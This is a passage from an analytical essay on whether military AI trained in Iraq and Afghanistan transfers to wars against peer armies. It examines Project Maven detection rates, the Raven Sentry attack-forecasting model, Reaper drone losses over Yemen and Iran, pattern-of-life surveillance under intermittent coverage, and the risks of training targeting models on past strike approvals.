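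More recent public numbers are mostly about speed. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that by all accounts its performance has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon exercises, but it gives no detection rate. Computer vision has certainly advanced since 2024, and Maven's detectors very likely have too. The public cannot see how much they have improved, or whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar terrain has narrowed. That gap matters for a war in a new place, because a better model that scores 90% on familiar terrain might score 80% in an unfamiliar jungle, or only 40%.

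A figure of about 30 percent recurs for new terrain in Project Maven's early years, for the Philippines, for Ukraine in 2022 and for snow in 2024. This may not reflect a general rule about detectors in unfamiliar settings, since the figures may come from different tests with different definitions, or people may simply have remembered a round number. All of them, however, show detectors performing worse in new conditions, and nobody has told Manson about a model that worked as well in a new theatre as it had before.

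### The price of retraining

The parameters that Maven's software had learned in the desert failed in Ukraine, but the organisation behind it replaced them, and retraining made the software useful there within about three months. This is strong evidence against the view that a force with a background in counterinsurgency data will go on being misled by it. Shultz and Clarke claim that the methods carry over, and Ukraine supports that claim better than anything else in Maven's history.

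The Americans had unusually favourable conditions in Ukraine, though, because they were not themselves at war. Their satellites kept working, their data centres were on another continent, their contractors were safe from missiles, and Ukrainians were dying to hold the line in the meantime. In a war over Taiwan, China could attack or jam the satellites that supply new pictures and cut the links that transmit them. Chinese warships are also unlikely to sit still in a line. The strongest remaining part of the critics' case is probably Manson's point that the military wants AI above all for speed in the opening days of a war, when the models would perform worst.

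Retraining weakens the argument, because it limits the claim to the first weeks of a war. How long that period lasts depends on how fast the force can collect and label pictures while under attack. That speed can't be determined from the war in Ukraine, because nobody was attacking the people who did this work.

The case for the old data also lacks evidence. No one has published a comparison between the old models after retraining and new models trained only on images of Ukraine. Defenders of the old data assume, as their argument requires, that the years in Somalia and Afghanistan gave the engineers a head start in software as well as in experience. That may be true, but it is also possible that the old footage contributed nothing and that a team with the same habits would have done equally well without it.

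The Pentagon has acted as though the critics were right about the images. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. The team found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after each mission, and after some resistance it got the Navy to hand over the data. It also added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, infrared sensors, destroyers and buoys. One official told Manson that the Americans were "basically watching" the Chinese military all the time to get training data.

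This is in effect retraining in advance, and it has gone only moderately well. In the summer of 2025 the team showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Dan Caine, that an algorithm could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson says that accuracy is lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data, and that automatic target recognition on the drones themselves has not been successful. A drone boat with one camera can lose its target if seawater splashes the lens. Some officers would accept such errors at sea, because a miss would hit water and they expect civilian ships to have left, which would also make detection easier.

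Collecting images before a war also has a limit, as the tanks in Ukraine showed. Peacetime images of destroyers mostly show them clean, intact and sailing in plain view, and very few show them on fire.

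## Raven Sentry, a model that forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry was built to forecast which Afghan government centres insurgents would attack in the coming days, a harder task than labelling what is already in a picture, as Project Maven's detectors do. Intelligence officers at NATO's headquarters in Kabul and at an American-led special operations task force began building it in late 2019 with engineers from a commercial firm. It ran full-time from October 2020 until the war ended in August 2021. Nobody has tested it in another war, so claims that it would fail against Russia or China are inferences from its design.

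Most public information about the system comes from *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024), an article for the US Army War College. Thomas Spahr was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate in Kabul from July 2019 to July 2020. He took part in the project and later interviewed its analysts, so he knows it well but is hardly neutral. He left the post three months before the results he reports.

### How the system worked

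The Americans wanted a forecasting model because their drawdown was leaving them with less intelligence and fewer analysts. For years they had been able to "soak" a threatened area with surveillance aircraft and draw on a large network of informants. As troops left, the aircraft moved to other regions, and informants became hard to keep without troops nearby. Insurgents took advantage by attacking district and provincial centres. The team wanted at least 48 hours' warning of such attacks.

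The team used only unclassified data, because the engineers had no security clearances and the Afghans needed to see the results. The analysts briefly tried CIDNE, the military's database of incident reports, but moving its records to an unclassified network took too much work. So although Raven Sentry was developed during a counterinsurgency war, the team trained it mainly on news reports and commercial satellite images.

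The analysts chose past attacks from press reports to train the model. They reasoned that if an attack on a government centre was big enough for journalists to report, commercial sensors had probably picked up something too. For each attack, they collected satellite images and social media posts from the preceding several weeks, covering places connected with it such as mosques, madrassas, known meeting places and insurgent routes. They then split the event into labelled parts and typed the results into spreadsheets. The basic unit of location was a one-kilometre square of the military map grid.

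Raven Sentry was trained on three databases of past attacks, then monitored 17 commercial sources of geospatial data, along with news reports and map data. It looked for anomalies, such as movement along an old infiltration route, a political gathering that might attract an attack, or residents behaving as if they expected trouble. A region's risk usually crossed the warning threshold only after several anomalies. "Influence" data could raise or lower the risk but contained no direct sign of an attack. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40°F (about 4°C), the moon was less than 30% illuminated, and it was not raining.

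Spahr gives no formula. The simplest score that fits the description is

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + Σ *v*ⱼ*c*ⱼ, with a warning if *R* > *T*.

Here *a*ᵢ measures how abnormal one kind of activity is, *c*ⱼ is a background condition such as rain, *w*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are weights fitted to past attacks, and *T* is the threshold. The real model was probably more complicated, but this version is enough to show what could go wrong elsewhere.

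Analysts turned the output into weekly reports. In one, they warned that insurgents would probably attack the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July. A report could also give an estimated death toll, for example 41 with a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 55, and mark the grid squares that looked abnormal. The analysts treated all this as raw reporting and checked it against classified sources. They tuned the model to miss fewer attacks, even though this meant more false alarms.

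### Why Afghan attacks were predictable

Insurgents repeated patterns from the Soviet war of the 1980s to a surprising degree. One of the analysts had worked with Lester Grau of the Army's Foreign Military Studies Office on templates of insurgent attacks that drew on patterns going back to that war. Some modern attacks took place at exactly the same locations as attacks on Soviet forces, at the same time of year, with a similar mix of fighters and identical weapons. Geography probably explains part of this, since the valleys and good ambush sites are the same.

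Large attacks also needed preparation. The researchers at Grau's office found that several small events close together in time tended to come before an attack on a district centre. These signs were faint and scattered, and older sensors and tools mostly missed them. Software that could search large volumes of satellite images made the old method practical.

Spahr says that the close matches with the 1980s occurred "in some cases" but doesn't say how many. Any comparison of two long wars in the same country will turn up some coincidences. The claim is still plausible, and a model that relies on thirty-year-old habits works only if the enemy still follows them.

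### What 70% accuracy means

In October 2020 the analysts judged that Raven Sentry had reached about 70% accuracy. Spahr never defines "accuracy", which could mean very different things here.

The 70% figure is unlikely to be the share of all judgements that were right. Quiet towns would dominate that measure, as empty patches of desert would for Maven, so a program that never issued a warning would score far above 70%.

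It could be precision, here the share of warnings that an attack followed. In that case the result depends on how long each warning lasted and how often insurgents attacked the place anyway. If attacks on a town come at random, once every *m* days on average, the chance of at least one in a window of *t* days is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

This chance is 70% for a twelve-day window, like the one for Jalalabad, if insurgents attack the town every ten days on average. Someone who knew only that the town was dangerous could therefore have matched Raven Sentry. If they attack every two months on average, the chance is only 18%, and a 70% success rate would be very impressive. These attack rates are invented, and Spahr doesn't report the real ones or compare the model with any such baseline.

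The figure could instead be recall, the share of attacks that the system warned about. A system that always warned about every town would score 100%, so to judge Raven Sentry a reader would also need the number of false alarms, which Spahr doesn't give.

Spahr also reports that in testing the model showed "sensitivity and alignment" to more than 41 insurgent attacks in five historically violent provinces, in most cases more than 48 hours ahead. That much warning is encouraging, because two days is long enough to reinforce a garrison. But "alignment" is not a standard measure, and Spahr gives no count of the attacks the model missed. If the 70% figure was the share of attacks caught, 41 successes would imply about 18 misses, though Spahr never links the 70% to the 41 attacks. Spahr also doesn't say whether any of these attacks were in the model's training data.

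The system may have been more accurate than it appeared, because operators used its warnings to direct surveillance and strike aircraft. If the Taliban saw a drone and called off an attack, a correct warning would have counted as a false alarm.

Spahr gives no results for Raven Sentry from the war's last weeks, which would be the most informative. In August 2021 the Taliban captured nearly all of the country's provincial capitals in ten days, and was no longer raiding towns and withdrawing as an insurgency does. Results from that period would give some evidence of how well the model forecasts attacks when the enemy changes its methods.

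### Which inputs would carry over

Movement detected by satellite is the Raven Sentry input most likely to be useful against a peer army. Any army has to move vehicles, fuel and ammunition into place before it can attack, and satellites can photograph them in Ukraine as well as in Afghanistan. Raven Sentry used both ordinary images and synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. Armies facing Russia are buying similar tools. Adamowski (2026), in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*, reports that Poland's military has contracted SATIM, a Polish company that specialises in radar images, for automated image analysis.

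Raven Sentry detected departures from normal activity, which makes sense on a quiet valley road where a few extra trucks stand out. Heavy traffic is normal near an active front, so a threshold set for Afghanistan might produce a warning in every square every day. The system also looked for preparations fairly close to the target, because Taliban fighters had to walk or drive there. A Russian missile can hit a town from hundreds of kilometres away with no unusual activity nearby beforehand.

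The historic infiltration routes and staging areas are all in Afghanistan, so they are useless anywhere else. Engineers could still use the idea of watching known approaches by substituting the railheads, bridges and main roads that a large army needs, but they would lose everything the model had learned about the Afghan locations.

Weather may be the most misleading input in a war between peer militaries, even though forecasts are available everywhere. Rain made an attack less likely in Afghanistan, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 11, 2025* (2025) notes that Russian armoured assaults in Donetsk appeared to come during rain, since rain and high winds hinder Ukrainian drones. One such assault involved 35 tanks and armoured vehicles.

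Suppose the threshold for a warning is 10 and unusual vehicle movement adds 11 points. If rain subtracts 2 points, as it might have in Afghanistan, the score is 9 and the model issues no warning. If rain adds 2 points, as the Russian assaults suggest it should, the score is 13 and the model issues one. This reversal in the relationship between rain and attacks is an example of concept shift. An analyst looking at the data feed would see nothing wrong, because the weather reports would still be available and correct.

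A single new weight for rain would not be enough either. *Russia Cuts Drone Attacks, But Ukraine Is Still Fighting Off Thousands* cites British estimates that Russia launched about 5,500 long-range attack drones in September 2025 and about 5,300 in October. Britain's defence ministry thought it highly likely that worsening weather explained the fall. So in October, bad weather seems to have encouraged Russian tank assaults but slightly discouraged long-range drone attacks. Dark nights and warm weather may not predict more attacks either, because darkness gives less cover from drones with thermal cameras, and frozen ground can make it easier for tanks to leave the roads.

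Market closures are a poor indicator of attacks by a peer army. Afghan shopkeepers closed early because they had some idea of what local fighters were planning, or could at least see them coming. A peer army's troops assemble behind their own lines, so people in the target town may know nothing until the shelling starts, and many will already have fled. Activity around mosques and madrassas is also a poor indicator, because a Russian brigade prepares at barracks, depots and railway stations.

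Stanley McChrystal, a former US commander in Afghanistan, gives an even more local example in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023). Afghanistan lacked refrigeration, so traders trucked grapes and pomegranates to Pakistan for storage and later brought them back. Bribes at Taliban checkpoints raised the price of the fruit, so market prices helped to track Taliban activity. This indicator would be no use against an army that doesn't fund itself through bribes at checkpoints.

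Raven Sentry used information about friendly activity, including events at Afghan police bases and political or military gatherings that might become targets. Any army would have such information about its own side, but a peer enemy chooses different targets, such as air defence radars and ammunition depots, so the model's weights would have to change.

Social media helped only occasionally even in Afghanistan, because the posts were imprecise and uneven in quality. Press reports matter more, since they supplied the examples the model learned from. Wartime governments often restrict reporting on enemy strikes, and journalists could not cover each of hundreds of attacks a day. But military records of new attacks would accumulate quickly. In October 2025, Russia launched over a hundred times as many long-range drones as there were attacks among Raven Sentry's reported successes. Those drones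 came in waves and were not independent events, but a team training a new model might still have enough examples within weeks. It would then have little reason to reuse the weights of the model trained on Afghan data.

### Satellites and large armies

Raven Sentry was built to make up for aircraft that had left, and it relied on commercial satellites. So it is not open to one of the critics' main objections, that models from Iraq and Afghanistan depend on aircraft that no one shot at. Companies have photographed Russian forces from space throughout the war in Ukraine. Russia can hide equipment, interfere with radar images and predict when satellites will pass over, but it has not been able to stop the companies from taking pictures.

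A large army is also easier to see than a raiding party. Russia assembled well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, with tents, fuel, artillery and field hospitals. A Taliban attack on a district centre might need a few dozen men and some motorcycles.

US Northern Command, which defends North America, tested this kind of warning in July 2021. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) describes an exercise in which a peer competitor threatened a supply line such as the Panama Canal. The commander, Glen VanHerck, said software could learn the average number of cars in a car park and watch for changes. According to The Independent, he also mentioned aircraft parked on a ramp and submarines about to leave port. These anomaly signals resemble Raven Sentry's but involve different places and objects. No real enemy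 was preparing an attack or trying to conceal one, so the exercise mostly tested how fast the command could gather and share data.

NATO is planning a much larger system. *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes leaked documents about a network of satellites, drones, radars and ground sensors from Finland to Romania, meant to spot a Russian attack early. The alliance evidently believes that large preparations leave visible traces, but the plan is not evidence of how reliably software would interpret them.

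Spahr doesn't suggest using Raven Sentry unchanged in a new war, either. He insists that a military that buys such a model must constantly maintain it, because sources of information appear and disappear. He also expects enemies to learn to trick these systems, much as Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to obscure the view from American aircraft. A peer army could drive empty trucks back and forth until analysts started ignoring warnings about trucks.

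### Warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion

Rhombus Power, which says it built Raven Sentry, is also the source of the best-known claim that AI gave warning of an attack by a large army. Spahr doesn't name the firm that built Raven Sentry, but a post titled *The Economist* by Gradient Consulting, which represents Rhombus, credits Rhombus with the system. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that Rhombus later predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80% certainty, four months in advance, for an unnamed US government client. Rhombus's software drew on more than 5,000 streams of open data in 250 languages.

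Rhombus's chief executive, Anshu Roy, told The National that the software flagged important locations where activity had changed sharply, then identified key people there and examined their purchases and other patterns of life. He said these patterns suggested that they were preparing "for the long haul". This is a more transferable version of the market closures in Afghanistan, and it relies on the behaviour of people around the attacking force rather than people around the target.

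Rhombus has not published the wording of its forecast or shown how many other invasions it gave a high probability. A single success also proves little. If one forecaster says 80% and another tosses a coin and says 50%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Showing that the 80% was well calibrated would take dozens of forecasts, including some about attacks that never came.

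Four months before the invasion was late October 2021, when newspapers were starting to report a new Russian build-up near Ukraine. American officials were soon warning of a possible invasion, based on intelligence from many sources. The hard part was predicting whether Vladimir Putin would give the order. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine that spring, then pulled many of them back.

This weakens the argument that a peer army's preparations are easier to detect. What matters is how much more often a build-up appears before an attack than without one:

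odds of attack after seeing the build-up = odds before × P(build-up | attack) / P(build-up | no attack).

Better satellites make analysts less likely to miss a real build-up, but they don't prevent exercises and bluffs, which lower the share of build-ups that lead to an attack. Large armies regularly stage such shows of force, while the Taliban probably had less reason to gather fighters outside a district centre for show. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, which involved significant air and naval activity and put governments on alert but were not followed by an attack.

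Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, reached a similar view after interviewing officials, academics and people in the industry. They call the Rhombus predictions "reportedly accurate" and consider both them and Raven Sentry promising, but they found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Wars are too rare to provide many training examples, and leaders' decisions can be impulsive or deceptive. Models that predicted the location of events did better, but they usually forecast a week or less ahead and covered small areas.

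### Forecasting attacks once a war has begun

Raven Sentry also produced short-term forecasts for small areas. Its approach makes more sense during a war than for predicting an invasion, because wartime attacks are frequent and the enemy's general intention is already clear.

Ukraine now has a model for roughly this purpose. InternetUA's *Україна та НАТО створили дві ШІ-моделі для артилерії та прогнозування атак* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces and NATO have developed "Model No. 13", which forecasts Russian drone use near the front. It uses past data, weather and the current battlefield situation to estimate how many drones will come, what types, where and when. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026) describes the model as ready for integration into the army. The ministry says the developers have tested it on real data, but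 the announcement includes no accuracy figure.

Another NATO model shows that a method can be reused on a very different subject with new data. Its creator, Talia Beech, explains in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) that she first built it to study where endangered birds concentrate and how many there are. She has since applied it to Russian military movements, and NATO is helping to integrate it into Ukraine's command software. "The science stayed the same," Beech says. A team adapting Raven Sentry could likewise keep the grid squares, the search for anomalies and the practice of working backwards from each attack, but refit every weight on new data.

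## Drone surveillance and pattern-of-life analysis in defended airspace

Raven Sentry could work from occasional satellite pictures because it looked for unusual activity around a town. To hunt an individual insurgent, analysts had to watch him much more closely and learn his habits well enough to identify him and predict where he would be next and who would be near him. They did this largely with drones that could circle overhead for a day at a time. A country with working air defences can shoot those drones down, which would be a problem even if the software that analyses their video made no mistakes.

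### How analysts build a pattern of life

Suppose an informant links a walled compound to a bomb-maker. A drone films it around the clock while analysts log everyone who comes and goes. After a week or two they have a baseline of normal activity. Two men leave at seven, a van arrives at noon, and children play in the yard before dark. A van at three in the morning would then stand out. The analysts also follow the vehicles. If the van drives on to a second house, that connects the two places, and a phone that travels with the van may connect both to a name. Finally, someone has to judge whether one of the men is the bomb-maker, and when he is likely to be away from the children.

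Special operations analysts combined drone video with biometric data and the call logs of captured phones, according to Breaking Defense. Their units preferred capturing suspects to killing them, partly because they could question prisoners. A capture also gave them a good chance of finding out whether the analysts had picked the right man. The results of a missile strike on a headquarters far behind Russian or Chinese lines would be much harder to check, so analysts and anyone training a model on their judgements would learn less about the analysts' mistakes.

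Pattern-of-life analysis requires a drone overhead for days, a routine stable enough to learn, and few enough targets for analysts to track. In Iraq and Afghanistan, analysts often could not keep up, even though nobody was shooting at the drones. Against a peer army, they would have thousands of vehicles to follow, and the enemy might move a headquarters every day to avoid being hit, leaving little routine to learn.

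Before one of the last American strikes in Afghanistan, on 29 August 2021, drones followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours. Analysts mistook the driver, an aid worker, for an Islamic State bomber, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. No one threatened the drones, but eight hours was not long enough to learn a stranger's routine, and the analysts took his ordinary errands for preparations for an attack.

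### What an interrupted view does to the baseline

The effect of losing the drone for most of the day can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose vehicles visit a site twice a day on average, at random times. An analyst who watches for a total of *T* days should see about *N* = 2*T* visits. Counts of random, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is √*N*, so the relative error in the estimated rate is

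√*N* / *N* = 1/√*N*.

The table compares 14 days of continuous surveillance with 14 days in which the analyst can see the site only 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day.

| | Unbroken view | View 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours watched | 336 | 16.8 |
| Expected visits seen | 28 | 1.4 |
| Relative error in the visit rate | 19% | 85% |
| Chance of seeing no visits at all | Practically zero | 25% |
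| Time needed to reach a 19% error | 14 days | 280 days |

With an error of 85%, the analyst can barely tell whether the site is busy or abandoned. The one-in-four chance of seeing nothing is worse, because an analyst may take it as evidence that nobody visits. If the visitors were relatives bringing food to an old man who lived there, the file would contain no sign of civilians. Waiting 280 days would solve the sampling problem only if everyone kept the same habits through nine months of war.

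Departures from routine are also much harder to catch. Suppose six vehicles arrive one day instead of the usual two. An analyst who watches all day sees six, which would happen by chance on about one ordinary day in sixty. An analyst who can watch only 5% of the time has about a 26% chance of seeing any vehicle that day, compared with 10% on an ordinary day. A single sighting is weak evidence that anything has changed.

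Real visits are often more regular than the Poisson model assumes. With an unbroken view, analysts can easily learn that a supply truck comes at noon every day, so the 19% error is too pessimistic for such visits. But regularity can make an interrupted view worse. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at about the same local time each day, so one that passes at 10:30 a.m. would miss the noon truck every time, and taking more pictures at that hour would not help. Interruptions also make it harder to connect one place to another, because two still pictures can show a truck at a depot and a similar truck at a school without showing whether it was the same truck.

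### The Reaper over Yemen and Iran

The US Air Force's main aircraft for this work is the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone used heavily over Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* gives its flight time as more than 27 hours and lists infrared cameras, radar and equipment for collecting electronic signals among its sensors. At 27 hours a flight, fourteen days of continuous surveillance would take at least 13 flights, and more if travel time is included.

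Watching one site for two weeks takes many flights, so even a small risk per flight adds up. If air defences shot down a Reaper on 2% of flights, the chance of losing at least one aircraft over the two weeks would be 23%. If they did so on 10% of flights, it would be about 75%. Both loss rates are hypothetical, because calculating the real ones would require the number of flights as well as the number of losses, and only the losses are public.

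The losses began to mount over Yemen, where the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of the north, had surface-to-air missiles. Gambrell (2024) reported in *Another MQ-9 Reaper drone goes down in Yemen* that the Reaper that came down there on 29 May 2024 was potentially the third that month. The Houthis brought down more than a dozen between late 2023 and March 2026. Some of their missile systems found aircraft with cameras and infrared sensors, which give off no radar signal, so the target got little warning. The Houthis have no modern air force and are not a peer adversary, so even an enemy much weaker than China can stop drones from watching the ground safely.

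In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States lost Reapers much faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a CBS News report of 9 March that 11 had already been lost. ABC News (2026) reported more than a dozen losses by 17 March, including some Reapers destroyed on the ground. EurAsian Times' *MVP of Iran War* (2026) cites a May report to Congress that about 24 were lost in the first six weeks. On 13 August, three US officials said at least 45 had been lost, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026).

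The August figure of 45 covers Iran alone. The Washington Times (2026) reached the same total in June by adding 28 Reapers lost in the Iran war to 17 drones that the Houthis had shot down over nine years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) also lists 45 in an update of 5 October, but it cites the August report, so it is not a separate count. Linnemann (2026), in *MQ-9*, reports that by 7 November Iran claimed to have shot down 56.

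The size of the remaining fleet provides a rough check on the reported losses. The Air Force had about 165 Reapers before the war and the Marine Corps another 20. In May Lt. Gen. David Tabor told the Senate that about 135 were left. He very likely meant only the Air Force's aircraft, which would mean about 30 had been lost by then, close to the counts of 24 and 28 from May and June. If he meant both services, the loss would have been about 50, more than officials acknowledged three months later.

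Air defences did not cause all of these losses. One official told the reporters that an unspecified number of Reapers crashed after their operators lost the communications link. Nobody has said whether Iran jammed those links, but a peer enemy would attack the connection that pilots need to fly a drone from another continent.

American commanders still valued the Reaper despite its losses. Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, called it "perhaps the most valuable player" of the war in testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum* reports that Tabor told senators the remaining aircraft could still maintain continuous surveillance in several theatres. Losing a Reaper doesn't kill a pilot or require a rescue, so commanders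 can reasonably fly it where they would not risk a crew.

But the praise is mostly for hunting missile launchers, not for pattern-of-life analysis. Over Iran, Reapers found launchers, some of them moving, and then attacked them or guided other aircraft's bombs. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who flew the MQ-9, said that finding such targets was Central Command's top priority. This success is weak evidence that pattern-of-life analysis is still possible in defended airspace, because a crew can recognise a launcher by sight and strike it within minutes, while working out who lives in a house takes days. Reaper losses fell to roughly one a week after the first six weeks, but the aircraft may not have become any safer, since there was a ceasefire in April and the fighting afterwards was less constant.

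China's air defences would probably be harder on Reapers than Iran's were. Even before the Iran war, the Air Force had considered retiring the Reaper because it was too slow and visible for the Pacific. General Atomics, the manufacturer, closed the production line in 2025. The Pentagon now wants drones it can afford to lose. Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026) quotes a notice in which the Pentagon calls reliance on aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against layered defences. Lt. Gen. Chris Niemi told reporters in September that the Air Force had sped up work on a replacement, the "massed modular aircraft", because of the losses (McDonald, 2026, *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development*).

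Cheap drones could make some pattern-of-life analysis possible again. If a second drone arrives an hour after the enemy shoots down the first, the analyst loses an hour of observation but can still use the baseline of normal activity. This would work only if the military could replace drones as fast as it lost them. Cheaper drones will also probably carry weaker cameras or have to fly closer to their targets.

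### What satellites, intercepts and small drones record

Until such drones exist in large numbers, analysts will have to rely more on other sources. Each records something different from a Reaper's video.

| Source | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Still images of wide areas, by day or, with radar, at night and through cloud | What happened between pictures, and which vehicle went where |
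| Signals intelligence | When, and often roughly where, a phone, radio or radar transmits | Anyone who stays silent, and often whoever is standing nearby |
| Small drones | Close video of a small area, often for less than an hour | Sites far behind the front, and any long unbroken record |

A model built for Reaper video cannot be applied directly to satellite imagery or intercepts. Maven needed new training images when it turned to satellites, and intercepts contain no images for such a model to analyze.

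Analysts can learn much more from two sources together than from either alone. For example, a satellite may show trucks at a farm while an intercept places a brigade's radio there. CSIS reports that Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor of Project Maven said that analysts had previously spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. More sources also give analysts more material to search. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

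A large army also has many similar sites for analysts to compare, which insurgents rarely had. If analysts watch each of 100 fuel depots 5% of the time for fourteen days, and each depot gets two visits a day, they should see about 140 visits, enough to estimate the average depot's traffic to within about 8%. They would learn how Russian or Chinese fuel depots normally work, and could notice when the whole network became busier. They would still know almost nothing about any particular depot, including whether a family had moved into the building next door.

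Pattern-of-life analysis probably remains useful for understanding units and supply networks, but much less so for identifying individuals. That may be enough for most purposes in a war between armies, since an attacker doesn't need to know a tank driver's name. Knowing who else is nearby is still important, and interrupted surveillance does the most harm there.

### Rules learned from past strikes

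Besides images, a model could learn from the decisions commanders made in these wars. Each pattern-of-life file that reached a commander ended in a decision to strike, wait or stop. A developer could use those decisions as labels to train a model that ranks new targets by how likely a commander is to approve them. There is no public evidence that the US military has done this. CSIS describes the Maven Smart System comparing factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel, which doesn't require records of past approvals. But users can upload documents for the system's language-model tools to analyse, so old strike files or rules of engagement could influence the tools' advice.

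A model trained on strike approvals would learn the policy in force when commanders gave them. The "near certainty" rule that applied in Somalia until 2017, for example, set a higher standard than the law of war. *Don't let overly-restrictive strike policies hamper the fight against the Islamic State* (2021), a commentary published by Duke University, objects to a proposal by two Army majors to raise the standard from "reasonable" to "near" certainty, arguing that the change would make terrorists harder to attack without satisfying critics.

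The standard of certainty also determines how long a drone has to watch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts start with even odds that a man is the right target, and that each full day of consistent video multiplies those odds by 1.5. They pass 75% certainty after three days and 95% after eight. If the drone can watch only 5% of the time, collecting eight days of video takes 160 days. A model fitted to approvals under the 95% rule, which made sense when the drone could stay overhead, would then recommend almost no strikes in defended airspace.

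The records would also reflect inconsistent policies. The policy changed in Somalia, and the campaign against the Islamic State in Mosul and Raqqa put more weight on speed. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) describes commanders arguing that a fast victory would save more civilians than a careful, slow one. A model trained on all these decisions, without a record of which rules applied to each, would learn a mixture of policies that no commander had ordered.

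*The 18th Gap* (2021), by Lt. Gen. Charles Pede, then the Army's top lawyer, and Col. Peter Hayden, makes a similar argument about people. A 2017 Army study had found seventeen gaps in the force's readiness for conventional war. Pede and Hayden added the gap between what the law of war requires and what soldiers and the public had come to expect after years of precise strikes under tight rules. In *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (2025), Modirzadeh calls their paper the most influential text in a wider effort by military lawyers to prepare the law for war with a peer. Articles of War's *Curing the COIN Hangover* (2023) gives an example of mistaking such expectations for law, the belief that a policy of zero civilian casualties reflects a legal requirement.

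Pede and Hayden feared that commanders with these habits would hesitate and lose soldiers. Pede gave an example in Articles of War's *Mind the Gap* (2024). In 2020 he spoke to six senior infantry commanders after a training exercise in which an enemy in a fortified city had shelled them. Instead of firing back, they had checked with headquarters, though they believed they already had the authority. The law would have let them attack enemy soldiers even if those soldiers weren't shooting, subject to its rules on civilians. The example comes from one exercise, and Pede doesn't say how often other commanders hesitated or why.

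Those concerned with civilian harm mostly accept the distinction between law and policy. World Politics Review's *Get the U.S. Military Out of the Counterterrorism and Nation-Building Business* agrees that the law permits more than most civilians believe, but adds that humanitarian groups know this and that asking for stronger rules is different from pretending they already exist. The disagreement is about which policies to keep. Muhammedally (2021), in *Counter-Terrorism Hangover or Legal Obligation?*, worries that some officers, to prepare for total war, want to abandon practices that reduce civilian deaths. *The Human Factor* (2022) argues that these practices matter beyond counterinsurgency because future wars will probably be fought in cities. Modirzadeh doubts that the lawyers' project is as modest as they present it, and thinks it could change how the United States interprets the law.

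Pede and Hayden's argument implies, correctly, that a software model shouldn't treat an old policy as law. But Pede also expects commanders in a peer war to have much less information when they judge proportionality, the legal test that forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A developer who simply loosened the model's standard would do so just as its estimates of who was in a building became less reliable.

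It would be safer for the model only to estimate facts, such as how many people are in a building and how uncertain that number is, while commanders and their lawyers openly set the standard for a strike and change it when the policy changes. That would keep old approvals out of the software. It would not supply the missing days of video, and it would do little good if people approved the model's targets without checking them, a concern that also arises in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

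### Chinese maritime militia before a war

Bryan Clark's example of militia vessels that pass for fishing boats in the South China Sea is the best case for using pattern-of-life analysis against a peer, because the analysis happens before any shooting starts. A boat that anchors beside a disputed reef for three weeks without lowering its nets is probably not there to fish.

Conditions here largely meet the old method's requirements. Aircraft and satellites can return to the same waters for months, the boats have home ports and habits, and analysts can follow a limited number of them closely. The Marine Corps operates its 20 Reapers mainly in the Asia-Pacific and had lost none by August 2026. Clark also considers a Chinese "fishing boat" that enters Vietnamese waters to provoke an incident. Its transmissions, port of origin and crew's contacts could help show who sent it, and a commander could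 then respond by exposing the operation or jamming its communications instead of firing a missile. Much of this information is commercial or public, though Clark warns that software can combine it only if the formats are compatible.

The militia can adapt by switching off or faking the signals that ships broadcast, or by sending real fishermen along as cover. War would also end most of the routines. Fishing boats would stay in port, and militia crews might start carrying supplies or laying mines. The baseline of peacetime behavior would lose most of its value within days, but the links analysts had made between particular boats, owners and militia units would last longer. Analysts would still have good reason to watch a boat they had identified as a militia vessel in peacetime, even after its behavior changed.

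## Guided-weapon hit rates before and after GPS jamming

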